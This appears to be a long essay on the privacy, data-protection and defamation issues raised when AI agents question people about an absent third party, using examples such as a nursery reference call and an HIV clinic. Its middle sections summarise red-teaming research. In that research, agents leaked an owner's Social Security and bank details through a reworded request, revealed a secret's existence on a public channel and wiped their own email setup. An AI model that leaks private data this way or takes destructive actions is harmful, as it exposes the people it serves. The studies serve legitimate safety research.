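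The organisation must provide this information within a reasonable period, and within a month at the latest. If it plans to pass the data to somebody else, it must provide the information by the time it first does so. A nursery that questioned someone Dana had not named could therefore reject her in the first week and tell her about the call in the fourth, although she could argue that this was not a reasonable period.

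The duty to give notice has four main exceptions. An organisation need not tell people what they already know, which covers much of the call to Lee. It also need not give notice if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of collecting the data. The other two exceptions apply when a law expressly provides for the collection and protects the subject's interests, and when professional secrecy forbids disclosure. An employer investigating fraud could use the impairment exception to delay notice, but only until the evidence was safe. EU countries can add other exceptions, for example to help detect crime.

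The organisation also needs a legal ground for asking. Regulators distrust consent in hiring, because an applicant can hardly say no. Employers more often rely on *legitimate interests*, a ground that the EU's Court of Justice has divided into three conditions. The organisation must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the data must be necessary for it, and the subject's interests and rights must not outweigh it. The third condition depends heavily on what the subject could reasonably expect.

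The nursery's call to Lee easily passes this test. The nursery has to keep children safe, a manager who watched Dana work knows things that no certificate shows, and applicants expect employers to call their referees. If the agent instead used social media to find parents whose children Dana had looked after, and messaged them all, the inquiry would probably fail. The nursery would have the same interest in asking, but it could have learned most of what the parents knew from Lee, and Dana would not have expected the messages. Questions about her health would need a further legal ground, and separate rules apply to criminal allegations.

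### Whether the household exemption covers a personal agent

The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice has read this exemption narrowly. In 2014 it refused the exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. In 2018 it did the same to Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who took notes about people they met while preaching door to door, partly because the preaching reached beyond the preachers' private lives.

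The user who asks about her new boyfriend has a better claim to the exemption than either. Her reason is private, and she may well keep the answers to herself. But she can't be certain of the exemption, because her agent would be contacting people outside her household to collect information about a man without his knowledge. She would probably lose it if she published the answers on the open internet, because the Court held in 2003 that such publication was not a household activity.

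The exemption does not cover the company that runs her agent. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. Whether the company must notify the boyfriend depends on its role, because Article 14 binds only *controllers*, the people or organisations that decide why and how to use the data. If the company only follows her instructions, she is the controller and is exempt, so nobody has to notify him. But if the company uses his friends' replies for its own purposes, such as training its models, it becomes a controller too and must notify him, unless an exception applies.

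The 2018 ruling might lead to a broader answer. The Court held that the Jehovah's Witness community shared responsibility with its members because it organised and encouraged their preaching, even if it never saw their notes. A company that advertised its agent as a way to check up on dates might similarly share responsibility with its users. That would be harder to argue if a user came up with the idea herself.

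### People whom research participants talk about

Medical surveys have raised the same problem. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University sent adult twins a questionnaire about their own and their relatives' health. One twin's father opened her copy and found questions about himself, including whether he had suffered from depression or had abnormal genitals. He complained to federal regulators that nobody had asked his permission.

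In January 2000, the regulators suspended research on people at the university because they had found failings in its ethics board's work that went beyond the father's complaint. Among other things, they criticized the board for not considering whether the twins' relatives were also research subjects.

American rules define a human subject partly as a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information. That could include a participant's father who has never met the researcher. A strict reading would make it very hard to study families, since each participant mentions parents, siblings and former spouses. A federal advisory committee later recommended that ethics boards decide case by case, considering how much researchers collect about the other person, how sensitive it is, whether they can record it without identifying anyone, and what harm it could do. Boards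 can also waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would not be feasible without a waiver.

By the committee's criteria, the nursery's inquiry needs more justification than the twin survey. The researchers were interested in families in general and could have replaced the father's name with a number. The nursery wants to know about Dana in particular, and a bad answer may keep her from getting the job. But research ethics is based on the assumption that a study can usually do without any one person. A nursery can't exempt applicants who would rather not be asked about, because they may be the ones it most needs to ask about.

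### What happens when investigating someone becomes cheap

An agent can also collect a great deal about someone before it questions anybody. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compiles dossiers on people from online sources open to anybody. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) explains that these sources included social media, public registers and commercial databases, among them services that search leaked data.

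About 140 volunteers let the agent investigate them, and 89 of them read their dossiers in full and answered a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and about 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover. In one case the agent worked out that two of a volunteer's relationships had overlapped, revealing an affair that the volunteer had thought was "well hidden".

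The researchers also hired three professional investigators and gave them and the agent 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators spent about four hours on each case and got 55% of the answers right, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that accuracy for $16, and got 78% right when the average cost rose to $70.

All of this was online research. The investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they might in an ordinary case, and seven people is a small sample. The experiment also did not test how well an agent would do if it rang someone's friends. But an agent could use a dossier to choose which friends to ring, and mistakes in the dossier could mislead it. Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in theirs. When the researchers checked 20 volunteers' dossiers closely, about 3% of the claims were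 false, and 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. The agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and ringing the volunteer's employer to check would have made matters worse.

Paleka and colleagues argue that the effort and expense of investigating people have always protected privacy online, because the average person was not worth investigating. American courts recognise a similar idea, *practical obscurity*, which holds that facts scattered across many places are hard to find even if none of them is secret. The volunteers' median estimate, that a human would need 30 hours to produce their dossier, supports the argument. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2020), a study of online infidelity forums, also supports it. Forum users recommended private investigators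 as a legal and ethical way to check on a partner, but often as an expensive last resort.

Cost protected people only crudely, though. It deterred the merely curious, but it also deterred people with little money and good reason to be afraid, and it hardly deterred a rich and vengeful ex-husband. It also limited interviews less than searches. Calling a boyfriend's friends has never cost much, but most people didn't do it because it was embarrassing and he would probably hear about it.

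When an agent questions an absent person's friends, it spares the user the embarrassment of calling them. The friends can still tell the absent person about the inquiry, unless the agent deceives them or persuades them to keep quiet. This is often the only way the absent person would find out, so an agent should not ask the friends to keep the inquiry secret just to spare the user an awkward conversation.

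A company that can afford to have an agent track down and question five of a man's acquaintances can also hardly justify not notifying him by claiming that contacting him would take disproportionate effort.

### When an agent can ask without consent

Consent can't be a condition of every inquiry, since some inquiries are meant to uncover what the subject is hiding. Investigations of workplace misconduct are a clear example, for the reasons discussed after the Vail letter. But those reasons apply only when there is an allegation. When interviews cost almost nothing, an employer may be tempted to have an agent question all its employees about one another. Before contacting anyone, the agent should know what misconduct is suspected and why the respondent might know about it.

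Protecting children can justify even more secrecy. If a teacher suspects that a father is hurting his son, asking for the father's permission to make inquiries could put the boy in danger. Under British guidance, professionals do not need consent to share information in order to protect a child. Those professionals have training, colleagues to consult and a duty to record their reasons, while a worried neighbour with a personal agent may have none of these. If the agent asked other neighbours about the family, it might alert the father or ruin an innocent man's reputation. It would do better to help the neighbour report the concern to child protection services.

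Journalists often ask about people who would refuse permission, and a right to refuse would mostly benefit the powerful. The GDPR requires EU countries to make exceptions for journalism. Reporters still cannot access everything. In the United States, for instance, FTC staff say that a reporter may not obtain a consumer report for an article. Good reporters put their allegations to the subject before they publish, so the subject gets late notice and a chance to answer but cannot veto the story.

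*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes an AI tool that did groundwork for journalists, producing more than 60 reports on named people in the first weeks of an investigation. The tool drew on documents and did not interview anyone. If a reporter wanted an agent to question people as well, the agent could reasonably ask who would contact the subject for comment, and when. Anyone can claim to be a journalist, and the question helps the agent check whether the user is behaving like one, which includes intending to seek a response.

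Some absent people can't be asked for consent. A patient who arrives at hospital unconscious would almost certainly want somebody to ask his sister what medicines he takes, but he might not want anyone to ask her about his debts. The agent can assume consent for the first question but not the second. When he wakes, the hospital should tell him that the agent called his sister.

Missing adults are a harder case because some of them left on purpose. A man looking for his wife may be worried about her, or she may have left to get away from him, and an agent can't tell which from his account. When British police find a missing adult, they don't normally tell the family where the person is without that person's permission. An agent could similarly send any leads to the police rather than to the husband.

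### What Dana and the new partner are owed

Dana already knows about the call and supplied Lee's name, so she has had notice of a kind and has agreed to the obvious questions. She may still not know what the agent will ask or what happens to the answers. The nursery could send her a message beforehand:

> "Our AI assistant will phone Lee Morgan on Tuesday. It will ask when you worked together, how reliable you were and how you behaved with the children, and it may ask follow-up questions on those subjects. We won't contact anyone else about you without asking you first. If Lee says anything that might count against you, we'll tell you and listen to your side before we decide. Is there anything we should know before we call?"

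In the United States, this would not replace the separate form that the FCRA requires if the nursery uses an outside agency. But it helps Dana more than the form does, because the last question lets her explain the hospital appointments before Lee mentions lateness. If Lee suggests talking to the deputy who approved the late starts, the agent should check with Dana first, even if her written authorisation already allows the call. The deputy may now work somewhere Dana has also applied.

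Promising to hear Dana's side may make Lee less frank, because Dana has only one referee and will know who complained. The nursery can reduce this problem by telling Lee in advance that it gives applicants a chance to respond. It may lose some candour that way, but an accusation that Dana can't answer is also less reliable.

The new partner has had no notice and has agreed to nothing. He has a weaker claim to a hearing than Dana, because nobody needs a good reason to stop seeing someone, but a stronger claim to notice, because he did not apply for anything or offer any referees. If the user is just curious, the agent should decline to question his friends secretly. It can suggest that she ask him directly, or ask to meet his friends. The volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study seem to have been wary of secret inquiries too. According to 爱范儿, 42% thought that AI assistants should usually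 refuse to profile people, and only 14% thought that they should usually help. But they were judging online dossiers, and had just read their own.

If she is afraid of him, keeping her questions secret is justified, but messaging his friends is a bad way to do it because any of them may tell him. The more dangerous he is, the more harm that could do. Since 2014, people in England and Wales have been able to ask the police whether a partner has a history of violence, and the police can answer without telling him. A domestic abuse service can also help her plan what to do. The agent can't check whether her fear is real, and a jealous or controlling user might claim to be afraid too. But it can refer her to the police or a support service without checking, because both will make their own assessment and neither will give a jealous user a list of the partner's former girlfriends.

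## What a question reveals about the absent person

A question can reveal private facts about Dana or the new partner before anybody answers it. Under contextual integrity, that disclosure needs as much justification as the answer does. (A question can also suggest something false, which is a matter for defamation law.)

### Four ways a question gives information away

Suppose a patient called Martin Hall has missed two appointments at an HIV clinic and isn't answering his phone. The clinic's agent rings his neighbour:

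> "Hello, this is an AI assistant calling from the Eastgate HIV Clinic. Is Martin Hall taking his tablets again?"

The neighbour learns from the question that Martin has tablets to take. She also learns from the word "again" that he used to take them and stopped. Linguists call this kind of built-in assumption a *presupposition*. It holds whether the answer is yes or no, so she learns that he stopped even if she says "No, he isn't" or hangs up without answering.

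The asker's identity reveals the most. Most patients of an HIV clinic have HIV, so even if the clinic's agent asked only "Could you ask Martin to ring us?", the clinic's name would reveal his probable diagnosis to the person who answered. That name could appear on the phone's display before the agent speaks.

The choice of whom to ask also reveals information. The neighbour may conclude that the clinic can't reach Martin, or that he has no family nearby. Sometimes the choice alone exposes a secret. Health workers who trace the partners of someone with a sexually transmitted infection usually don't name the patient. But a man who has had only one partner in the past year knows who the patient is as soon as they tell him to get tested.

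The agent has to deal with each of these separately. Dropping "again" hides the lapse, and dropping "tablets" hides the treatment. If the clinic is part of a general hospital, the agent can truthfully say that it is calling for the hospital. If it then asks "Have you seen Martin this week?", the neighbour learns little more than that a hospital wants to reach him. Her answer won't reveal whether he is taking his tablets, but she was never likely to know that, and the clinic only needed to find out whether he was all right.

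The new partner's friends could also learn something from who is asking. If he hasn't told them he is seeing anyone, they will find out when his girlfriend's agent messages them.

### How debt collectors may ask where someone is

American debt collectors have faced this problem under federal law since 1977, when Congress passed the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. With a few exceptions, the Act bans them from communicating with other people about someone's debt. But debtors move, so the Act lets collectors ask others where a debtor is, under conditions set out in the U.S. Code's *§1692b. Acquisition of location information* (2024).

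The collector must first identify himself and say that he is confirming or correcting location information about the person. He may name his employer only if expressly asked, and he must not say that the person owes a debt. If he writes, he can't use a postcard, and nothing on the envelope or in the letter may show that he collects debts. Once he knows that a lawyer represents the person on the debt, and can easily find the lawyer's name and address, he must contact only the lawyer, unless the lawyer doesn't reply within a reasonable time.

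He may normally contact each respondent only once. He can try again if the respondent asks him to, or if he reasonably believes that the first answer was wrong or incomplete and that the respondent now has the right one.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has repeated most of this in its own regulation. *§ 1006.10 Acquisition of location information* defines location information as the debtor's home address and the telephone number there, or the debtor's place of work. A collector therefore can't use this exception to ask a neighbour whether the debtor has bought a new car. The rules are unlikely to change soon. The Bureau is loosening many others, but the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) lists only one debt-collection item, which concerns the test for "larger participants" that determines which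 firms the Bureau supervises.

These rules handle the content of the question well and the asker's identity fairly well, but they do little about who is asked. A collector can lawfully call the debtor's boss, who may find it odd that a stranger wants to confirm an employee's address.

The collector must also actually be trying to find the debtor. In *Patricia Evankavitch v. Green Tree Servicing LLC*, Judge Krause (2015) describes a collector that called the neighbours of Patricia Evankavitch, who had fallen behind on her mortgage. It asked one of them, Mr Heim, to have her call back, and he passed the message on. Two months later the company called the Heims at least three more times, until he told it to stop. A jury awarded Evankavitch $1,000. The company appealed, arguing that she should have had to prove that it wasn't seeking her location. The appeals court held that a collector who relies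 on the exception for locating a debtor has to prove that it applies. Krause noted that there was little sign the company had tried to find out where Evankavitch was, and that it seemed to be using the neighbours as a "message service".

A company that sends an agent to question people could voluntarily adopt the same standard and, before each call, record what it needs to know and why this respondent might know it.

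AI voices make the location rules harder to follow. The FCC requires a call with an artificial voice to begin with the name of the business responsible for it, but the 1977 Act lets a collector name his employer only on request. A voice agent can't obey both rules if they are read literally. The CFPB's regulation also requires callers to identify themselves "individually by name", which a program can hardly do. Until regulators settle this, a collector would be wise to have a person make these calls.

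### When the respondent wants to know more

Martin's neighbour can reasonably want to know who is asking about him and why, and he can reasonably want to keep that from her. The 1977 Act entitles her to a little information at first and more if she asks. If she asks whom the collector works for, he has to tell her, even if a name like "Apex Debt Recovery" reveals the debt, so Martin's privacy depends on whether she thinks to ask.

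Voicemail is worse, because the caller can't know who will play it. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Edwards v. Niagara Credit Solutions, Inc* (2009), a collector had left more than a dozen messages on a woman's answering machine without saying that it was a debt collector, as the Act required. It left this out on purpose, because a relative or roommate might overhear and the message might then break the ban on telling other people about a debt. The court ruled against the collector, but a later case from the same court shows that its fear had some basis. According to Justia's page on *Hart v. Credit Control, LLC* (2017), a voicemail counts as a communication under the Act if it reveals that a debt collection company called and explains how to call back, even if it gives no details of the debt.

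If an agent can't be open with the respondent without exposing the subject, it has three options, and debt collection law illustrates two of them.

A caller can give a neutral purpose that is true, as debt collectors can with the *limited-content message*, which the CFPB created in 2020 for debtors' voicemail. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.2 Definitions*, the message must contain a business name that doesn't suggest debt collection, a request to reply, the name of someone to contact and a telephone number. It can include a few optional details, such as a greeting and the time of the call, but mentioning the "credit card receivables group" disqualifies it. The CFPB's *Debt Collection Rule FAQs* confirm that leaving only this message doesn't break the ban on communicating with third parties, so it solves much of the problem in *Edwards*. A collector who knowingly leaves the same words on a friend's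 voicemail loses this protection, because the message has to be for the debtor.

A neutral purpose is discreet only if the asker's name is neutral too. Martin's clinic can use the hospital's name, if it has one. An independent HIV clinic can't, and it would have no discreet way to ask the neighbour if its agent must say on whose behalf it is acting, as the European Commission believes. The clinic shouldn't make up a bland name for the occasion. A bland trading name seems acceptable if the respondent could use it to trace the organisation, but a name that can't be traced is close to a pretext.

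A hospital's agent also needs an answer ready for a neighbour who asks "Is he ill?" If it says "I can't discuss his health", the neighbour will probably take that as a yes. "I can't go into why I'm calling, but you don't have to answer" is better, provided the agent says the same when it calls about a lost umbrella. If it explains its calls whenever the reason is trivial, people will learn that a refusal to explain means the reason is serious.

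If Martin's sister collects his prescriptions, the clinic can ask her about his tablets without telling her anything new. Similarly, US health-privacy rules generally let a clinic tell relatives or friends who are involved in a patient's care what is relevant to that involvement, unless the patient objects. But it is hard to find out how much the sister knows. She may know that he takes tablets every morning but wrongly think they are for his heart. The agent can't check by asking "Do you know about his diagnosis?", so it needs a record of what Martin said she knew.

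The collector in *Edwards* complained that if it had to identify itself, it couldn't leave messages at all. The court replied, as quoted by the law firm Severson, that nothing in the Act entitles a collector to leave them. The same can be said to anyone who claims to need an answer from the neighbour. The clinic can write to Martin, or send a nurse in ordinary clothes to knock on his door. That costs more than a call from an agent, and may take too long if he is in trouble. Still, if an agent finds no way to ask without exposing him, it should report that to its principal as a proper result.

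Asking someone who already knows is usually the best of the three, because the agent can be open with the respondent without revealing anything new about the subject. Giving a neutral purpose comes second, because it doesn't tell the respondent everything, and she may resent that if she later discovers the reason.

### What people will accept an agent saying

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people in the United States to judge messages that passed on private information. The 60 scenarios came from PrivacyLens, an earlier collection of situations in which sharing the information would break a privacy norm. In one, someone tells a mutual friend about a domestic violence survivor's new daily routine.

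The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model write nine versions of the message for each scenario, which varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person. The mildest version in the domestic violence scenario was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version called her Emily and named the park where she jogged each morning and the organisation whose meeting she had attended. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person discussed. A human sent the message in half the conditions, and the sender's AI agent sent it automatically in the other half. Each participant judged ten scenarios, which produced 1,650 sets of nine yes-or-no ratings.

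Using an agent made people less tolerant of identifying information, but not of disclosure in general. When the message was about a third person, recipients accepted the fully identifying versions 13 to 15 percentage points less often if an agent sent them, and the more detailed anonymous versions about 14 to 16 points more often. The people discussed, who have the most to lose, showed no significant shift on any single version.

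An agent can't ask the neighbour about Martin without identifying him, so it can't make the change that people in the experiment cared about most. It can leave out detail, but in scenarios about other people, detail made less difference once the message named the person. Acceptance was already so low that more detail could only lower it a little further.

People also disagreed with one another. Two participants in the same role, judging the same scenario under the same conditions, gave matching answers on only 59% of the versions on average. A developer therefore can't work out from a survey what Martin would mind his neighbour hearing, so the clinic should ask him when he registers.

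The participants judged written statements in imagined situations that the researchers had chosen for breaking norms. They might be more forgiving of a question with an obvious purpose, such as finding a missing patient.

### What agents give away

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

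One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash didn't share the password, but it revealed that there was a secret by posting on a public Discord channel that it would "reply silently via email only". When the researcher pressed it to delete her email, Ash eventually wiped its local email setup, but the original message remained on the mail provider's server. The next day, when its owner asked it to write about the previous day, Ash described the incident on a social network for AI agents.

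In another case, the researchers planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused when a researcher who was not the owner asked directly for the Social Security number, but sent him the whole email, including all these details, when he asked for that instead. A third agent, Doug, grew suspicious of a request to set up a meeting with its owner and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address while doing so.

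Each of these agents protected the information it recognised as secret but disclosed something closely related. A clinic's agent that never says "HIV" but gives the clinic's name would make the same mistake. Shapira and colleagues also found that agents failed to keep track of who knew what and who could see which channel. An agent that can't keep track of these things will struggle to word a discreet question.

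The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were trying to cause them and didn't measure their rate. Ash and Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5 and Doug ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The developers of both models have since released newer ones.

### Leaks through search queries

Both studies concern statements. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to questions, because it measures what an agent's web searches reveal about the private documents it has read. The benchmark contains 1,001 tasks, most of which need both a company's internal files and the public web. A second language model acts as an eavesdropper and sees only the search queries, in order. It tries to guess what the agent is researching, answer specific questions about the company, and state true private facts without being given a question.

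In the researchers' example, an agent runs two searches about a fictional grocer's online traffic growth in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in the company's files and then runs a third search, for something else that involves that figure. No single query contains the fact that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%, but an eavesdropper can infer it from all three. The last query leaks information in much the same way as "again" does in the question about Martin's tablets, because the agent based it on something it already knew.

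Gurung and colleagues tested six openly available models, whose queries frequently leaked private information. Telling the models to protect privacy helped only some of them, and training a model only to answer correctly made it leak more. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with an added penalty for revealing queries. The share of tasks in which the eavesdropper got at least one private fact fully or partly right fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while the model's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%.

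Applying this to phone calls takes some inference. The secrets belonged to companies, and the listener was a model that saw every query, whereas a neighbour might hear only two questions. But the neighbour knows Martin and may have noticed that he has lost weight or that a taxi collects him every other Tuesday, so a small hint could be enough for her to guess the rest.

The other privacy tests that Gurung and colleagues compare with their own don't measure what a respondent learns when an agent questions them about someone else. PrivacyLens checks the emails and posts that agents write, AgentDAM checks whether agents use more personal data than they need on websites, and SPILLage checks for oversharing on shopping sites. TOP-Bench checks whether an agent's final answer combines harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion. *MosaicLeaks* would be easy to adapt for this purpose by letting the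 eavesdropper hear only the agent's side of the call.

### Working out the least revealing question

An agent, or the person who sets up its task, can work through three steps before each call:

1. List what the respondent already knows about the subject. Count only what the subject or a reliable record confirms, and leave out guesses.
2. Draft the question and remove every fact that it doesn't need. Check its content, its premises, the name the agent will give and the reason for choosing this respondent.
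3. Compare what is left with the list. Anything that isn't on the list is something the call will disclose. If the subject would want to keep it secret and hasn't agreed to share it, don't ask.

For the call to Lee, the first step gives the dates Dana worked there and whatever Lee saw of her work. The agent doesn't need to mention Dana's other applications or her current employer. The call still reveals that she has applied to the nursery, which Lee may not know, but Dana gave Lee's name for this purpose, so the agent can go ahead.

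If the nursery wanted to ask Dana's current boss instead, the second step wouldn't help, because any reference question, however brief, would reveal that she is looking for another job. The agent should stop and go back to Dana.

Leaving the first step to the agent in the middle of a call is risky, because the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study were bad at keeping track of who knows what. The clinic could have a member of staff, or a separate program with access to Martin's file, prepare the question. The agent that makes the call would get only his name, the neighbour's number and the wording. It can't reveal a diagnosis it has never seen, but it also can't tell which follow-up questions would be dangerous, so it should keep to the script and pass anything unexpected back to the clinic.

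An agent has to check what all its questions in a conversation reveal together. A neighbour who is asked whether a kidney patient is usually out on Mondays might infer nothing from the question. If the agent then asks about Wednesdays and Fridays, and whether anyone drives him home, the neighbour may well work out that he is on dialysis. The same can happen when an agent asks several friends one harmless question each, because friends talk to each other.

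An agent can also remove too many facts from its question. A neighbour who hears only that a hospital is looking for Martin may imagine something worse than the truth and tell the other neighbours.

The third step needs an exception for emergencies. If the clinic has good reason to think Martin is lying ill in his flat, finding him matters more than keeping his diagnosis from the woman next door. Someone at the clinic should make that decision and probably phone the neighbour too. Even then, the caller can ask her to knock on his door without telling her what is wrong with him.

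## When a question or a report is defamatory

The clinic's question about Martin's tablets would harm him by revealing something true, but a question can also do harm by suggesting something false. If the nursery's agent asks Lee whether Dana stole from work, and she never did, Lee may begin to doubt her without telling her why. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and it sometimes covers questions.

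### What Dana would have to prove

Each American state has its own defamation law, within limits set by the Constitution. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements under Delaware law: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, a reference to the claimant, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower someone in other people's estimation or to put them off dealing with that person. In most states, a private person like Dana must also show that the defendant was at least careless about the truth. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, even if the defendant felt no spite.

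English law is more favourable to claimants because the defendant has to prove that the statement is true, and the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. But since 2014 claimants have had to show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that this depends on the statement's actual effects, and not only on how bad the words sound.

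*Publication* only means communicating the statement to someone other than its subject, so telling Lee is enough. The number of people who hear it affects the damages, but someone can lose a job even if only one person hears it. As Dana's former manager, however, Lee probably knows why she left, and an accusation that Lee knows is false will do her little harm. The agent could do more damage by asking the same question of a colleague who had never heard of any theft.

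Defamation is *slander* when spoken and *libel* when written. People who sue for slander usually have to prove a financial loss, but courts in both countries generally drop this requirement when the words accuse someone of a serious crime or of being unfit for their work. An accusation that a nursery worker stole would normally fall under both exceptions. If the software repeats the accusation in a written summary, the summary is libel.

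### When a question counts as a statement

American courts rarely treat a question as an accusation. In 1990 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* asked who would benefit more from a charity's campaign to sell the public $15 snack packs for American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, the soldiers or Roger Chapin, the campaign's organiser. Chapin sued, arguing that the question implied he was pocketing the money. In *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder*, Hall (1993) ruled for the newspaper. Judge Hall wrote that a question can conceivably be defamatory, but only if readers could reasonably take it as asserting a false fact, and that "inquiry itself, however embarrassing or unpleasant to its subject, is not accusation". If a claimant objects only to what true statements imply, the words must also suggest that the author intends or endorses the implication.

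The federal appeals court in Washington followed Hall in *Abbas v. Foreign Policy Group* (2015). *Foreign Policy* magazine had asked whether the sons of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, were growing rich off their father's system, and one of them sued. The court dismissed the claim, partly because someone who asks a question normally signals that they don't know the answer.

Both articles were about public controversies, where the Constitution protects the press most strongly. A court might read an agent's question about a nursery worker less generously. But the point about not knowing the answer applies to a reference call at least as well as to a magazine article.

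English judges seem more willing to find an accusation in a question. In November 2012 the BBC broadcast an allegation of child abuse against a senior Conservative politician from the Thatcher years, without naming him. People online wrongly guessed that it was Lord McAlpine. Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, then tweeted "Why is Lord McAlpine trending? \*Innocent face\*". In *McAlpine v Bercow* (2013), the High Court held that the tweet meant he was a paedophile who had abused boys in care. Although it was worded as a question about why people on Twitter were mentioning him, many of her followers knew about the broadcast and could tell from the mock innocence that she was connecting him with it.

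So a developer can't make a question safe just by checking its grammar. If the nursery's agent tells Lee "We take theft very seriously here" and then asks why Dana left, Lee will hear an accusation that the question alone wouldn't contain.

### Three ways to ask why Dana left

Suppose the nursery has heard a false rumour that Dana stole from her last employer, and wants its agent to check.

"Why did Dana leave?" implies only that she left, which is true and which she has presumably told the nursery herself. Without a remark like the one about theft, a court is unlikely to find the question defamatory.

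"Did Dana leave because of theft?" mentions a crime but leaves open whether she committed it. It could also mean that Dana quit because someone else kept stealing from the staff room. *Toney v. WCCO Television* (1996) explains that under Minnesota law, some statements are defamatory on their face, some could never be, and some can reasonably have either a defamatory or an innocent meaning. This question is in the third group. Under *Chapin*, the nursery would probably win because its agent asked about theft and did not assert it.

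The nursery would face more legal risk in England. Judges there distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate, and all three can be defamatory. The agent's question probably doesn't imply that Dana is guilty, but even to prove that there were grounds to investigate, the nursery would normally have to point to something Dana did, not just to a rumour.

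"Did you know Dana was sacked for theft?" accuses Dana even though it is phrased as a question. "Know" presupposes that she stole, much as "again" carried a presupposition in the question about Martin's tablets. *Chapin* would give the nursery little protection, since almost anyone would take this as a claim about what happened. Adding "we think" wouldn't help much either, because in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) the U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt opinions that imply a provably false fact. Loaded wording may also distort what Lee remembers.

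The nursery can learn what it needs without mentioning the rumour. Its agent can ask every applicant's referees, "Did you ever have concerns about this person's honesty?" If Lee asks what prompted the question, the agent can truthfully reply that it asks everyone.

### Qualified privilege, and how to lose it

*Qualified privilege* protects some defamatory statements even when they are false, because people could hardly give or seek references if every mistake exposed them to a lawsuit. In English law, it applies when the speaker has a duty or interest in sharing the information and the listener has a corresponding duty or interest in receiving it. The standard example is a former manager who answers a prospective employer's questions. American states have similar rules, and many also have statutes that protect employers who give references in good faith.

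The privilege can also cover the person asking, since an employer often can't check a suspicion without mentioning it. If the nursery had a serious report that Dana stole, it could raise it with the manager who would know. The privilege can apply in private life too. In 1837 an English court held that a man was entitled to warn his mother-in-law about the character of the man she was about to marry. A woman who fears her new partner could argue that her interest in asking about him is at least as strong, but mere curiosity would be a much weaker basis.

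Malice defeats the privilege. In England, malice usually means that the speaker did not believe the statement or was indifferent to its truth, though a dominant wish to injure the subject can also be enough. The House of Lords held in 1974 that carelessness and prejudice don't amount to malice if the speaker honestly believes what he says. Courts in many American states ask whether the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and some also consider spite. If Lee knows that Dana never stole anything but says she did because Lee is still annoyed that she left, Lee loses the privilege.

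Telling too many people also defeats qualified privilege. A recruiter making calls personally would rarely phone twenty of Dana's former colleagues about a rumoured theft, but an agent could message all of them in a minute, and most would have no reason to know of the rumour. An agent makes a similar mistake if it questions whoever answers Lee's phone or leaves the question on a shared voicemail.

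Someone who keeps the privilege can still face other claims. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care when giving a reference, so a careless referee can be liable in negligence even without malice. In the United States, by contrast, if a consumer reporting agency handles the inquiry, the Fair Credit Reporting Act blocks many defamation claims over information that Dana obtains through the Act's disclosure rules. Those claims can still proceed if someone supplied false information with malice or a wilful intent to injure her.

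### Repeating what Lee said

Suppose Lee says that Dana stole, and the agent writes in its summary, "According to the referee, Dana stole from her last employer." The attribution is accurate, but that is not a defence in itself, because the *repetition rule* in English law treats someone who repeats an accusation much as if they had made it. To defend the summary as true, the nursery or its vendor would have to prove that Dana stole, and a recording of Lee saying so would not be enough.

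American common law starts from the same rule. As Hall explains, it treated each republication of a libel as a separate wrong, but courts later limited this rule because it would have stopped newspapers from reporting public debates. Most states protect fair reports of official proceedings, and a few courts protect neutral reports of accusations that prominent people make against public figures. Neither exception covers what a manager tells a nursery's agent on the phone.

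The agent's report to the recruiter therefore depends mainly on qualified privilege, which should usually cover it because the recruiter needs to know. The risk grows if the agent repeats Lee's accusation to someone else. If the agent asks the deputy, "Lee Morgan told us Dana stole from the petty cash. Is that right?", it spreads the accusation to a new listener and exposes Lee as well. The agent could get the same information without accusing anybody by asking, "Who looked after the petty cash, and were there ever any problems?"

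Summaries also carry a risk of misquotation. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised that a fabricated quotation can injure someone's reputation, partly because quotation marks make a claim more credible. The claimant was the person misquoted, who in a reference call would be Lee. But if software turns "some petty cash went missing while she was here" into "she took the petty cash" and puts it in quotation marks, Dana has a grievance too, because a recruiter has no reason to doubt words that seem to be Lee's own.

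### The AI defamation cases so far

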